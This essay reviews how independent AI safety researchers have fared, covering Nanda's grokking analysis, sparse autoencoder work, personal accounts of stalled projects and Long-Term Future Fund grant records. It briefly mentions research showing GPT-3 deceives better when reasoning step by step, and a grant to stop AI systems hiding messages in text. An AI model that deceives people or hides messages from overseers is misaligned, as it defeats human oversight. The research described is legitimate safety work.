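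Nanda worked out from the network's internal numbers how it does the sum. It represents each number as an angle on a circle. For a number *a* the angle is *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number. It then adds the two angles by means of identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*).

Finally, for every possible answer *c*, it calculates cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

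A single wave of this kind would separate the answers poorly. With *k* = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and the one next to it scores 0.998. The trained network adds the results for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and an answer off by one would score about −2.

To check this account, the researchers deleted parts of the network's output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies made the network's predictions much worse. Deleting everything except those five reduced its error by 70%.

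Once they knew the final method, they could look for it earlier in training. They measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on its training examples without them. For roughly the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised. Between 1,400 and 9,400, it gradually built the circular method, although its performance on new sums hardly changed. Then, under a training penalty on large internal numbers, it lost the memorised answers, and its performance on new sums rose sharply. The apparently sudden change followed a long period of steady progress that didn't show up in ordinary test scores.

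This could matter for safety, because people would like some warning before an AI system acquires a dangerous ability. But the researchers had to understand the finished network before they could track its development, and they did much of the analysis by hand. Their measures apply only to one small task, and the researchers could not predict when the jump would come.

Nanda's grokking paper has held up well. Ngo, who criticises the enthusiasm for Wentworth's agenda in *AGI safety career advice*, lists the paper there among his favourite case studies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes grokking as the controlled setting in which researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) offers measures that don't depend on the task, but describes them as harder to interpret than Nanda's.

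The paper lists Nanda, Tom Lieberum and Jess Smith as independent researchers, and Lawrence Chan and Jacob Steinhardt as members of the University of California, Berkeley. Lieberum built the first minimal version of the experiment and noticed the surprising periodic patterns inside the network. Chan helped frame and write the paper and tested whether the results held for other small models. Steinhardt suggested presenting the work in terms of progress measures. More than thirty other people gave feedback, including Olah and Wentworth. In the acknowledgements, Nanda thanks the Anthropic team, especially Olah, for mentorship "without which this investigation would never have happened".

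Nanda did this work without an employer, but many people critiqued it, and he had learned his methods from some of the people who invented them. A trained researcher between jobs can evidently do excellent work on a problem small enough not to need a laboratory's resources. The case is much weaker evidence that he could have done the same work straight after university.

Nanda didn't stay independent for long before joining DeepMind. A few months after he arrived, the head of the interpretability team stepped down and he took over. His interviewer at 80,000 Hours credited him with mentoring about 50 people over his four years or so in the field. Nanda attributed his rapid rise mostly to luck, particularly to joining a tiny field just before it grew, when someone could very quickly become one of its most experienced people.

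### Independence beside a PhD, and as a short trial

Hobbhahn was doing a PhD at a research school in Tübingen, Germany, when the LTFF gave him a nine-month stipend to do independent AI safety research alongside it. He already had a good record of posting safety research on the Alignment Forum and belonged to a highly selective German scholarship programme. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn* reports that he published several new papers with leading researchers, then founded Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models and studies their internals. Apollo soon became a partner of the British government's AI taskforce.

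The AI Risk Mitigation Fund grew out of the LTFF's grantmaking team, and its page presents Hobbhahn's stipend as an example of that team's past work. The page is good evidence of what happened to Hobbhahn, but weak evidence of how such stipends usually turn out, because a fund looking for donors has a strong incentive to choose its best examples.

During his independent period, he was also recruiting other people to the field before he had finished his own training. Bergal and colleagues record that in May 2022 the LTFF gave him $50,000 to pilot a programme that would approach promising people and get them into AI safety faster. Even so, this may be the easiest of the successful routes to copy, since a student can return to the degree if it goes badly.

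Bart Bussmann had much less time. In 2023 the LTFF funded a two-month trial for him to find out whether he liked independent research, whether he was good at it, and which subjects suited him. He picked an open problem in each of several areas of alignment, worked on it for a week or two, and tracked how hopeful he felt and how much progress he made. Writing and running the code took less time than he had expected, but deciding what to do next and writing up the results took much longer. He concluded that he should have spent less time at the computer and more with pen and paper.

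He loved the freedom, but he found it hard to motivate himself, choose between starting a new project and finishing an old one, and decide whether he was allowed a day off. He spent the first month working at home and the second in a local office for people interested in effective altruism. The office helped a lot because he could complain to somebody when he was stuck and get quick opinions on his work. He had no collaborators and thought he should have some next time.

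After the first month he applied for another grant and didn't get it. He signed up with a food delivery service to pay the rent while he waited to hear from other funders, and he planned to enter a machine-learning competition for the prize money.

Bussmann later published on sparse autoencoders, which are used to find interpretable components in a language model. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) cites two of his first-author papers, from 2024 and 2025. One gives the autoencoder more flexibility in how many components it uses for each piece of text. The other trains small and large sets of components together, so that the small sets keep the general concepts while the large ones add detail.

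Nanda is the last author of both papers, which in machine learning usually means he was the senior researcher supervising the work. He told 80,000 Hours that he mentors people mainly through MATS, so Bussmann almost certainly did this research with regular supervision. The trial helped Bussmann find out that he wanted to do research and gave him some practice, but the papers he is known for are better evidence for mentoring than for working alone.

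### A loose group and a method that spread

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023), which Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Smith wrote with three others, is probably the strongest case for independent work by people early in their careers. Many of a language model's individual units, or neurons, respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to tell what the model is doing. One explanation is "superposition", the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern spread over many neurons. Cunningham and colleagues tried to recover those patterns with sparse autoencoders.

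They recorded the list of numbers, *x*, that a small language model produces at one of its layers as it reads text. They then trained a second network to rebuild each list from a dictionary of patterns, using as few patterns as possible. The training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + α‖*c*‖₁,

where *x̂* is the rebuilt list and *c* records how strongly each pattern contributes. The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding and the second penalises heavy use of the dictionary, with α setting the balance between them. In the smaller of the two models they mainly studied, each list had 512 numbers, so a dictionary twice that size held 1,024 patterns.

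Some of the patterns had clear meanings. One responded almost only to apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict the letter "s" next, as expected from words like "let's". To test many patterns at once, the researchers had GPT-4 describe each one from examples. A second language model then used the description to predict when the pattern would be active in other text, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The new patterns scored much better on average than single neurons or patterns found by older statistical methods. The advantage shrank in the later layers and almost disappeared in the last one.

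The dictionaries also lost information. When the researchers replaced one layer's numbers with the version rebuilt from the dictionary, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 25 is roughly the uncertainty of a choice between 25 equally likely next words.

This work could be done without a large laboratory. A training run took less than an hour on a single graphics processor. The cloud company CoreWeave provided the computing power through EleutherAI, an open research group that began as an online community, and OpenAI donated credits for the automated scoring.

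The authors were spread across several organisations. Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and Smith, who signed the paper as Logan Riggs, contributed equally and listed EleutherAI as an affiliation. Cunningham also listed MATS, and Ewart a student-oriented AI safety centre in Bristol. Robert Huben listed no affiliation and had a grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Lee Sharkey, who had the most experience with the subject, was at Apollo Research. He and two colleagues had written the earlier report that prompted the project, so the group did not have to come up with the basic idea.

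Cunningham and Smith had received their grants for other research. Bergal and colleagues list $20,000 for Cunningham in October 2022, for six months of research on how to stop AI systems from hiding messages in text or data that people think they understand. Smith received $40,000 the month before to study how a system's values form in response to rewards. Within a year, both were working on sparse autoencoders. This freedom to change direction is an advantage of independent grants. An employer might have allowed it too, but a junior contributor on a team with a fixed plan would have had to persuade someone first. Funders who judged the two only on their proposals would have missed this advantage.

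Established teams were working on the same idea. Anthropic published results from a very similar method in October 2023, a month after Cunningham and colleagues, and in 2024 applied it to its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. OpenAI also scaled it up. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) cites all of this work alongside the independent group's paper, which a leading machine-learning conference had accepted. Given Anthropic's results, the field would probably have had sparse autoencoders by the end of 2023 without Cunningham's group. The group added early confirmation from outside the companies and public code that others could use. The work also helped the researchers, and Cunningham later took a job at Anthropic.

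Researchers still use the method widely, though with less enthusiasm than in 2024. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes it as a scalable way to break a model's internal activity into interpretable patterns. But critics have found that these patterns can split or absorb one another in misleading ways, and that simpler techniques often do as well on practical tasks. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave the method lower priority in 2025 for this reason. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, still leaves open whether the model uses these patterns and how useful they are. Even if the method does not turn out to be the way to understand large models, the 2023 paper was a success by any ordinary research standard, since hundreds of people adopted and debated the method.

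### What the successes have in common

These people all had another way to support themselves if they didn't get a grant. Byrnes had a salary until his funding was certain, Hobbhahn could return to his PhD, and Wentworth could return to the well-paid profession he had left. Bussmann was in the weakest position, but he was prepared to deliver pizzas for income.

These researchers also had critics, although only some had supervisors. None of them spent a year working alone before producing a result. Wentworth and Byrnes found critics by publishing unfinished ideas, and Byrnes got some of his most specific advice from a rejection. Nanda and Cunningham had co-authors.

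Most of these researchers later joined or founded an organisation. Only Wentworth has made a long career of living on grants, and he works with a collaborator and has trained many other people. The others were independent for between two months and about two years. Independence gave Byrnes time to develop an agenda and let Cunningham's group change topic, but they did not treat it as a permanent alternative to a job.

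These similarities don't show what makes independent research succeed, because people who failed may have had the same advantages. Suppose 100 people try independent research, 90 of them have a technical education, and five succeed. Even if the education made no difference, there would be a 58% chance that all five had it. Only a comparison with the people who failed could show whether it helped.

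Some of these people might have done as well in a job. Nanda would probably have done good research at Anthropic if he had stayed, but Byrnes, who didn't want to move, could not easily have taken a job in the field. Apart from the two technical papers, which anyone can check, "success" here mostly means that funders and employers in a small community thought well of someone.

Bussmann's account is unusual because he wrote it before he knew how things would turn out. At that point he had two months of experience, a rejected application and no income. He was enthusiastic about independent research anyway, and recommended that others try it for two months. A reader in 2023 could not have predicted from it that he would be publishing with Nanda a year later.

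## Accounts of independent research that stalled or failed

Hobbhahn describes a typical disappointing grant, in which the researcher keeps scaling down the project and publishes a fragment of it as the money runs out. Hobbhahn is guessing that this is typical and gives no count of how often it happens.

In this story, only the funder's reader has to judge the plan, and that reader has a general knowledge of alignment and judges it before the work begins. Nobody who knows the specific subject has to look at it until the write-up is out. A supervisor could have helped by saying at the start that the plan was too big for one person, and by questioning it again at the first obstacle. Hobbhahn thinks the problem is mostly that independent researchers have to initiate so much themselves. They have to contact people, make plans and show others their ideas, which can feel scary to someone who isn't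 yet established in the field.

A few people have published detailed accounts of their setbacks, mostly to help others avoid the same mistakes. The dates, hours and rejections they report are more reliable than their explanations, because they can't know what would have happened if they had done things differently.

### Money, and what it depends on

Richard Möhn's *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) covers four years, during which he had funding for nine months. Möhn had a bachelor's degree in computer science and lived in Kagoshima, in southern Japan, where he wanted to stay for family reasons. From April 2016 he spent a year as a research student at the local university. He studied what happens when someone interrupts a system that learns from rewards, and spent a lot of time applying for jobs in alignment. He then worked part-time and wrote software, partly to impress potential employers,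 but none hired him.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, funded Möhn for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn settled on $5,000 a month, from which he had to pay his own social insurance and save for periods without income. He wrote 23 project definitions, chose one, studied the basics of machine learning for the third time, and ran some experiments. When Christiano's funding ended, two funds, including the LTFF, turned him down. AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams try out research projects, accepted him and chose his proposal for one of its teams, but he couldn't find money to live on while he took part. He quit in March 2020.

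Möhn's account includes a diagram of what independent research requires. Funding pays for time and travel. Researchers use the time to study and to do research, which produces results if they know enough. Travel helps them build relationships with other researchers, which also help them get results. They then use their results and relationships to persuade funders to pay for more time. Because each part of this loop depends on another, the loop is hard to enter from outside. Möhn had too few results because he knew too little mathematics and machine learning, and he needed more paid time to learn them.

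Möhn ran out of funding, and he said later that more of it would have unblocked everything else. But lack of funding may not have been the underlying cause, and his own diagnosis changed several times. Two weeks after publishing, he added that his biggest strategic mistake was trying to produce results and get hired from the beginning, when he should have spent 2016 to 2018 studying machine learning. In December he thought that doing projects might have been fine if they had all been in one area and built on each other. He also wondered whether he should have chosen programming language theory, which already interested him. All three explanations are plausible, but they suggest quite different choices for newcomers.

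One reply to Möhn quotes at length the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on books that compare successful and unsuccessful companies. Kahneman argues that these books are to a large extent comparing luckier firms with less lucky ones, so the patterns they find may not last. The same caution applies to people explaining their own failures. If one of the two funds had said yes, Möhn might have described the same four years as slow but necessary preparation.

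Another commenter thought applying only to alignment organisations had been very limiting, and suggested working as a machine-learning engineer anywhere for a year or two first. Möhn agreed, and couldn't remember why he had dismissed the idea. He had considered doing that after he quit, but the pandemic and his dislike of financial risk led him to take an ordinary software job as soon as he could. Each application to an alignment organisation had taken him up to a week, which he could have spent on research.

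Linda Linsefors, who was interviewing people trying to enter the field, asked Möhn what could have made a difference. He wished he had had a patient mentor in early 2016, with time for a weekly video call. The mentor would have needed to set the structure, because Möhn wouldn't have known what structure was good. He later added that the mentor should have noticed that he lacked machine-learning knowledge and told him to study for a year or two. Of these accounts, his is the clearest case in which supervision would probably have prevented the problem. But he would still have needed an income while he studied, and he knew of no alignment organisation that would hire him remotely. He was at a university for the first of the four years, but that doesn't seem to have given him the guidance he needed.

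### Lack of skill, and a better use for it

Jay Bailey also lacked machine-learning knowledge, but he had a grant to acquire it. After three and a half years as a software engineer, he applied to the LTFF for six months of upskilling. He proposed 50%, 75% or 100% of his salary at the time, and the fund paid 75%. He planned about 25 hours of concentrated work a week and managed about 20, with weeks ranging from 15 to 30. When he wrote about it five months later, he had already started a mentored placement at MATS and still had six to eight weeks of the grant to complete, so he had studied for roughly 360 to 400 hours.

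Bailey felt guilty about the missing hours but was happy with what he had learned. He had hired tutors for mathematics and machine learning, and before starting he had asked people at laboratories where he wanted to work to review his plan. Their advice helped him cut unnecessary prerequisites, such as the full linear algebra course he had thought he needed before using PyTorch, a machine-learning toolkit. Independent study worked for him, perhaps because he arranged so much help.

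Bailey had more trouble when he moved on to research. His *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* (2024) describes a disappointing time at MATS under Owain Evans, an experienced alignment researcher. Some of the problems were of his own making. He had applied to whichever mentors seemed likely to take him, because his goal was to get into the programme rather than to answer a particular question. Once there, he worked on his mathematics, although his strength was engineering. He had also turned down a place with Beth Barnes, who tested models for dangerous abilities. He doubted that governments or companies would act on a frightening result, and he didn't know that her team was already testing GPT-4.

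Supervision caused other problems. Evans's projects weren't quite ready when the scholars arrived. While they waited, Bailey and another scholar found within a day or two that GPT-3 became better at deception when it reasoned step by step. Evans asked them not to publish because he feared the finding could help people make models more capable. Bailey disagreed but complied, and was afterwards less inclined to start things himself. Apollo Research later demonstrated an improved version of the idea at an international AI safety summit. A scholar working alone could have published the result in the first week, though Evans may have been right to worry.

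Bailey next tried interpretability. In a two-week trial project, he fell so far behind his teammate that they agreed to continue separately, and a couple of days later he gave up. By then he had accepted six months of funding for another interpretability project, with Joseph Bloom. They studied a model that had learned to play a game by imitating another AI system's moves. Bailey found it hard to put in the hours and thought he had a general problem with productivity. He later realised that he hadn't known how to start. When he needed more information, he didn't ask for it, because he assumed a cleverer person would manage without it.

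They eventually found an arrangement that worked, in which Bailey did Bloom's backlog of small engineering tasks. Bailey suspected that Bloom was better at engineering too, but used comparative advantage to explain why this didn't matter. Suppose Bloom is five times as productive as Bailey at research and twice as productive at engineering. If Bailey spends two hours on engineering, he saves Bloom one hour, in which Bloom can do as much research as Bailey would in five. The project therefore gains more than if Bailey spends those two hours on research.

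At the end of the year, Bailey applied for jobs testing AI models, and the British government's AI taskforce hired him. He had struggled to direct the research but became useful as a contributor. When asked in the comments what he meant by not being suited to interpretability, he said he could probably do okay eventually, given time, mentorship and a proper organisation around him, but other people would get there faster and at lower cost. A good manager might have given him the engineering tasks in the first week, but he had one of the field's better-known mentors at MATS and still got little done there.

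### Stopping late and stopping early

Artyom Karpov, another software developer, gave himself about six months in 2022 to become a research engineer at an AI lab. The war between Russia and Ukraine began that February, and in the summer he moved to another country. His English wasn't good enough for the amount of reading he had to do, and he spent too much time on theory when he was better suited to engineering.

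In 2023 Karpov joined a project at AI Safety Camp and spent 453 hours on it over ten to twelve months, roughly ten hours a week. That is more than Bailey had spent on all his grant-funded study by his first report. The team's paper got into a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which many newcomers would consider a success. Karpov thinks the team should have published what it had when the camp ended, because the extra months didn't improve the results.

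Karpov contrasts this with a bounty programme run by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which accepted two of his proposals for tests of AI models. Each application took him a few hours, and the test that won a bounty took about three weeks to build. He concludes that beginners should do projects of one or two months that senior researchers or the wider community have approved. The advice is sensible, but the comparison exaggerates how much time he wasted, because he made it knowing which project had succeeded, and he might not have been able to build a winning test in three weeks without the earlier practice.

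The project also had a natural end date, which the team ignored. A researcher who had spent about a year contracting full-time for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, did the same. MIRI traditionally held that its research was very hard but that nobody else's had any chance of making AI safe. When the contract ended in September, the researcher set out to learn whether that was right, planning to read, write and talk to people until the end of the month, then stop and re-evaluate.

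When the deadline came, the researcher had learned some things but still didn't know what to do next, and they continued without setting a new deadline. For two more months, they mapped out disagreements and wrote dialogues with themselves while getting less and less done. They avoided other people out of embarrassment and came to dread sitting down at their desk. This ended when they stopped trying to choose the right kind of research first and applied for any opportunity to learn practical skills.

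In January the researcher went to London for a machine-learning engineering course, where they happily worked more than ten hours a day. Explaining half-formed ideas to other participants helped them clarify their own thinking. An experienced researcher spent a weekend helping them build a first version of an experiment, which finally gave them a manageable project. A supervisor would probably have ended the open-ended study at the first deadline. But they believe some of the ideas that came together in January began during those unproductive months, so the period may not have been entirely wasted.

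The software developer Boris the Brave stopped much sooner. His *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (2025) describes three projects he dropped while teaching himself AI safety on a sabbatical. The first built on a finding that language models add numbers using angles, much as Nanda's grokking network does. Because log(*ab*) = log *a* + log *b*, a model could in principle multiply numbers by adding their logarithms in the same way. He found a pattern inside the model that tracked the logarithm of a number, but removing it made no significant difference to the model's answers. He also found no sign of the angles.

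His second project concerned how models memorise facts. Neel Nanda had told him that the problem was "cursed", but he tried it anyway, using a small model that learned random true-or-false statements. It could store about two bits per parameter (an adjustable number in the model), which he later learned was already a standard result. He also came to understand that the problem is so hard because the model relies on coincidences among the random facts, so its internal workings have no general meaning to find. In the third project, he improved a new method related to sparse autoencoders by 10% on one measure, but wasn't convinced that the patterns it found were good enough to justify more time.

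One reader objected that these weren't really failures, since Boris had written up every project and shared code. The reader was more curious about projects abandoned earlier, and was surprised that Boris had so few collaborators. Boris answered that he had tried to join other people's projects but could never make the schedules fit, and that he had started all of these projects to learn. In the same half-year, he also completed three pieces of work that he considered useful.

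By the time of his next report, *My Minor AI Safety Research Projects (Q3 2025)* (2025), Boris had a mentored project with Redwood Research and had replaced "failed" with "minor" in the title. He was still trying small ideas on the side, and some still didn't work even though he had a mentor, but he hadn't lost much on any of them. One was a way to adjust how much attention a model pays to each instruction, using whatever inside the model distinguishes capital letters from lowercase ones. It looked promising at first but didn't work on a more advanced model.

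Stopping quickly suits someone on a sabbatical who mainly wants to learn. It would have been poor advice for Möhn, who thought he had changed subjects too often and kept starting from scratch. Karpov and Möhn drew nearly opposite lessons, so a newcomer who reads only one of them could easily correct for the wrong mistake.

### Working without colleagues

In *My first year in AI alignment*, a former software engineer describes spending most of 2022 on a single theoretical question, what "optimisation" is. The engineer had no mentor or research partner and didn't regularly discuss the work with anyone. A lifelong attention problem made it hard to concentrate. The best remedy was to pay students to sit nearby while they did their own work, but it was difficult to find enough of them to fill a 40-hour week. At the end of the year, the project still needed several months, and the engineer couldn't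 tell whether finishing it was worthwhile. Listeners tended to say "huh, neat", but they didn't find serious mistakes in the ideas or say that they could use them.

Readers of this account were much more encouraging. Two said they were confused about optimisation themselves and wanted to read the rest. One of them had separately started trying to work out the same things, and pointed out that an unfinished draft could save other people time. While working alone, the engineer had not learned that anyone wanted the work or that somebody was duplicating it. The engineer described the lack of regular contact as an ongoing failure, but also disliked the idea of taking research problems from somebody else, so peers might have helped more than a boss.

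A lack of progress can also lead to isolation. The former MIRI contractor had planned to talk to lots of people but stopped because they had so little progress to report. Bussmann's *My trial period as an independent alignment researcher* describes milder versions of the same feeling. He found the work hard to explain to friends and family and worried about wasting donors' money. Such researchers become less willing to show their work when it is going badly, which is another reason to schedule feedback in advance.

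### The same mistakes under supervision

Alex Turner's reflections on his PhD at a university in Oregon make it harder to blame independence for all of this. The PhD went very well by ordinary standards. NeurIPS selected two of his papers for special attention, and he went on to a research post at Berkeley. But Turner thinks he made profound mistakes during its last four years. He studied physics and mathematics partly because he felt he had to catch up with famous alignment researchers. He worried about looking foolish, and when he didn't understand something a respected person had written, he assumed he was at fault.

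Above all, Turner stayed with problems he found comfortable. He enjoyed proving theorems, and he worked on limiting an AI system's side effects and on proofs that many goals give a system reason to seek power. He later concluded that he should have left both subjects far sooner. In 2019 another researcher, Daniel Filan, advised him to put together a complete picture of the alignment problem. Turner told himself he should read more papers first, and didn't recognise this as an excuse until 2022.

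Turner had an institution, a supervisor and at least one piece of good advice, and he still spent years on questions he came to think were the wrong ones. He had changed supervisors to find one who would let him work on AI safety, which suggests that he largely chose the direction himself. A supervisor with strong views on alignment might have redirected him sooner. But supervisors also want publications, and the work he regrets was producing very good ones.

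A salaried job on an expert team can go wrong in a similar way. In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, Matolcsi describes his 15 months at ARC Theory, a small group that looks for mathematical ways to explain and predict how AI models behave. He doubted the group's approach from the start. He stayed because he thought that either his colleagues would convince him or he would show them it couldn't work, which would free several very able people to do something else. After about six months, their arguments were going in circles. After eight, two visiting friends noticed that he changed the subject whenever they asked about his research. He now thinks he should have quit then, but he stayed another seven months.

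One of his colleagues disagreed that the approach was so obviously unsound and thought only the finer details could settle the matter. Either way, Matolcsi was spending most of his time on objections he could neither prove nor drop. He blames "cowardice", since he was a mathematician who coded badly and feared he would find no other job in AI safety. When he finally applied elsewhere, he received offers from the European Union's AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute. His colleagues at ARC had been kind and receptive to his doubts, so he can't blame poor management. His salary may have made things worse, because no grant was about to run out and force a decision.

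A commenter on Matolcsi's post cited a large experiment in which undecided people tossed a coin. On important decisions, those whose toss came up for making a change were much more likely to make one, and were happier six months later, than those whose toss came up for carrying on. Another commenter replied that almost all of this effect came from people who quit jobs or ended relationships, and that the experiment relied on self-reports. Since Matolcsi was wondering whether to quit a job, the experiment is still some evidence that people in his position wait too long. It is weaker evidence about grantees, who have no secure position to leave.

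### How the causes overlap

In the table, "yes" means the problem clearly appears in the account, and "partly" means it seems to have mattered less. The last two rows are the supervised cases.

| Account | Money | Choice of question | Late stopping | Isolation | Lack of skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möhn | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Bailey | no | yes | partly | no | yes |
| Karpov | partly | partly | yes | no | yes |
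| Former MIRI contractor | no | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| Boris the Brave | no | partly | no | partly | no |
| *My first year in AI alignment* | no | unclear | unclear | yes | unclear |
| Turner | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Matolcsi | no | yes | yes | no | partly |

Eight accounts are far too few to estimate how common each problem is, and another reader might fill in some cells differently. But problems with money and isolation appear only in the independent cases, while choosing a poor question and stopping too late are at least as prominent in the supervised ones. An established team pays people and gives them colleagues almost automatically. It can help them choose a good question and stop in time only if someone there has better judgement than they do and is willing to use it.

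Lack of skill often contributes to the other problems. Möhn ran out of money partly because he didn't know enough to produce good results, and Matolcsi stayed too long partly because he couldn't code. A mentor can point out a missing skill early, but the newcomer still needs time and money to learn it. Upskilling is therefore a safer use of a first independent grant than original research, at least for people who start out knowing as little machine learning as Möhn and Bailey did.

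### The people who left without writing

Most of these writers stayed in the field. Bailey, Matolcsi and the former MIRI contractor found jobs related to AI safety, Turner found a research post, and Boris the Brave found mentors. Even Möhn, who left, came back later in 2020 to coordinate applications for an AI Safety Camp. Someone who ran out of savings, felt ashamed and returned to an old profession has much less reason to write publicly about it. The typical failure is therefore probably worse than the published ones, and lack of money may matter more than it appears to in the table.

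After talking to people in Möhn's situation, Linsefors made what she called a wild guess that most of them would quit within a few years unless they got better support. The field still doesn't have good numbers on this. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026) argues that organisations can easily count applications, completed fellowships and job placements, but seldom learn what happens to people later. It cites a survey of around 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes, in which 59% reported burnout and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The survey's sample was small and self-selected, and presumably missed most people who had already left. The survey also doesn't separate independent researchers from employees.

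*An AI safety career switch postmortem* describes a failed move into AI policy, not research. The writer, a former software developer in Canada, took a master's degree and applied widely without getting an interview. The writer tells readers who want career advice to look for a good survey of people who have tried the same thing rather than rely on one person's story. A survey of independent alignment researchers would have to track down people like Hobbhahn's typical grantee, who may have left only an entry in a funder's records and an unfinished post.

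## What grant records and grantmakers show

A funder's records include people who never wrote about their grants, so they correct some of the bias in personal accounts. But they also have gaps. For example, 52 of the people and groups the LTFF supported in the sixteen months to April 2023 asked it not to publish a report on their grant. Payment records also don't show what came of a grant, so someone has to investigate that separately.

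### What became of the early grants

Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) tries to assess how grants from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds turned out. Sempere judged 23 grants and left out another five, worth $195,000, because he saw a conflict of interest. All the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. For each grant, he briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, then asked whether it had achieved its stated purpose, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed.

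| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, went at least as well as expected. Sempere spoke of a 30 to 40% success rate, which is closer to the 41% of the money that went to these grants. He could find little about six of the grants, so the rate could range from 48% if all six failed to 74% if all six succeeded. When he followed up on some of the six, he learned that a few had led to work that was unpublished or hard to find.

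These figures cover every grant the fund made in those rounds, including grants for a YouTube channel about alignment and a community centre in Moscow. Sempere published no separate count of grants for independent alignment research. He told a commenter that individuals had done better than organisations, though there were few organisations to compare them with, and that most individuals pursuing research had done visibly well. The others seemed to have vaguer plans, but he admitted he might be calling their plans vague because the researchers had failed. Only one of the grants was for upskilling.

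This is encouraging for independent researchers, but it is one person's quick impression. Outsiders can't check it because Sempere showed his grant-by-grant judgements only to some of the fund's managers, to avoid shaming people who had taken a reasonable risk. He also noticed that grantees did significantly better if they had already done the kind of work they applied to do. Byrnes fits this pattern, since he blogged for about a year before he asked anyone for money. The results are therefore a poor guide to how a complete beginner would do.

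### A high bar and a trap

The fund's managers disagreed about independent research, partly in public. In *Long Term Future Fund May 2021 grant recommendations*, Adam Gleave, an AI researcher and one of the managers, wrote, "I tend to apply a fairly high bar to long-term independent research," because it is hard to be a productive researcher in isolation. He nevertheless backed a year of it for Adam Shimi, who had just finished a PhD on the theory of distributed computing. Shimi had been working with Evan Hubinger for months and had written a literature review that Gleave admired. Gleave's main worry was that Shimi's earlier papers had only six citations, but he thought it reasonable to pay for a year of research while Shimi looked for positions.

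A month later, in the comments on Jonas Vollmer's *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime! (LTFF & EAIF only)* (2021), xccf used Gleave's sentence as evidence that the managers were sceptical of independent researchers, and cited Sempere's finding that such people had outperformed organisations. Oliver Habryka, another manager, who also runs LessWrong, replied that this was "definitely not an accurate one-line summary of my stance". He said he knew of almost no other funder that had supported as many independent researchers, but added that there are "certain people for whom independent research is a pretty big trap". He expected independent work to produce many great things, but also to waste a lot of some people's ability and cause them some pretty bad experiences.

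Vollmer, who ran the organisation that houses the LTFF, believed the fund's highest-rated grant ever had gone to an independent researcher. As he understood it, the fund's managers thought independent research was really hard, "psychologically and intellectually", and wanted to avoid paying people to do it when they might do much better in an organisation.

The success of the people Sempere evaluated doesn't settle this argument in xccf's favour, because they had all passed the managers' screen. To show that the screen was too strict, somebody would have to find out what happened to the applicants the fund turned down.

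xccf had a better argument about who should decide. Applicants know their own psychology, their research interests and how well they would fit in various organisations, whereas a busy grantmaker knows little of this. xccf also thought grantmakers get misleading feedback, because people who want money defer to them. This is a fair point about self-knowledge in general, though newcomers who have never spent six months alone with a research question don't yet know how they will cope.

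The two then compared independent research with graduate school, which xccf thought could waste ability in the same way but for five to ten times as long. Habryka disputed that estimate, since many people leave a PhD that doesn't suit them, but he said he was even more hesitant to recommend graduate school than independent research. Gleave thinks PhDs generally teach research skills well and give people a valuable credential. So the managers disagreed at least as much about the alternatives as about independence. Gleave had made a similar point in the Long-Term Future Fund's (2020) question session the previous December. He said some of his colleagues worried more than he did about bad incentives in established organisations, especially universities, and were therefore more willing to fund people outside them.

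In that session, Gleave wanted "a compelling case that there's not an organisation" that would suit the applicant. A questioner objected that every entry-level job in AI safety was so competitive that a rejection was weak evidence of whether someone could do well. Asya Bergal, another manager, agreed and said this was one reason she was excited about funding independent work. Gleave largely agreed, saying he had seen PhD programmes reject extremely talented people he was sure they would have taken a few years earlier.

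He still saw grants mainly as a bridge. He estimated that AI safety organisations could grow by only 10 to 30% a year while still mentoring new staff properly. He expected them to catch up with the supply of talent in three to seven years (between late 2023 and late 2027), after which the fund would give a smaller share of its grants to individuals. He said he would become keener on long-term independence if independent researchers formed flourishing communities. The questioner correctly pointed out that the founders of the existing organisations had themselves started without mentors in AI safety, but nobody counted the people who started alongside them and did not succeed.

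### Rejections, waits and renewals

The fund's managers say in Zhang's *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* that they considered more than 1,000 applications between January 2022 and April 2023 and recommended more than 300 grants, worth about $13 million. The acceptance rate was roughly 30%, and it fell to 19% over the next eleven months. Both rates cover applications from organisations and for work outside alignment, and the fund published no separate rate for independent researchers.

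Much of the drop probably had little to do with the quality of applicants. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had been major donors to the field, collapsed in November 2022. Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. The managers raised their standard, and Bergal calculated that the new one would have excluded 28% of the grants they had made earlier in 2022. In mid-2023 they also put on hold about 40% of the grants that met the new standard, because they didn't know how much money they would have.

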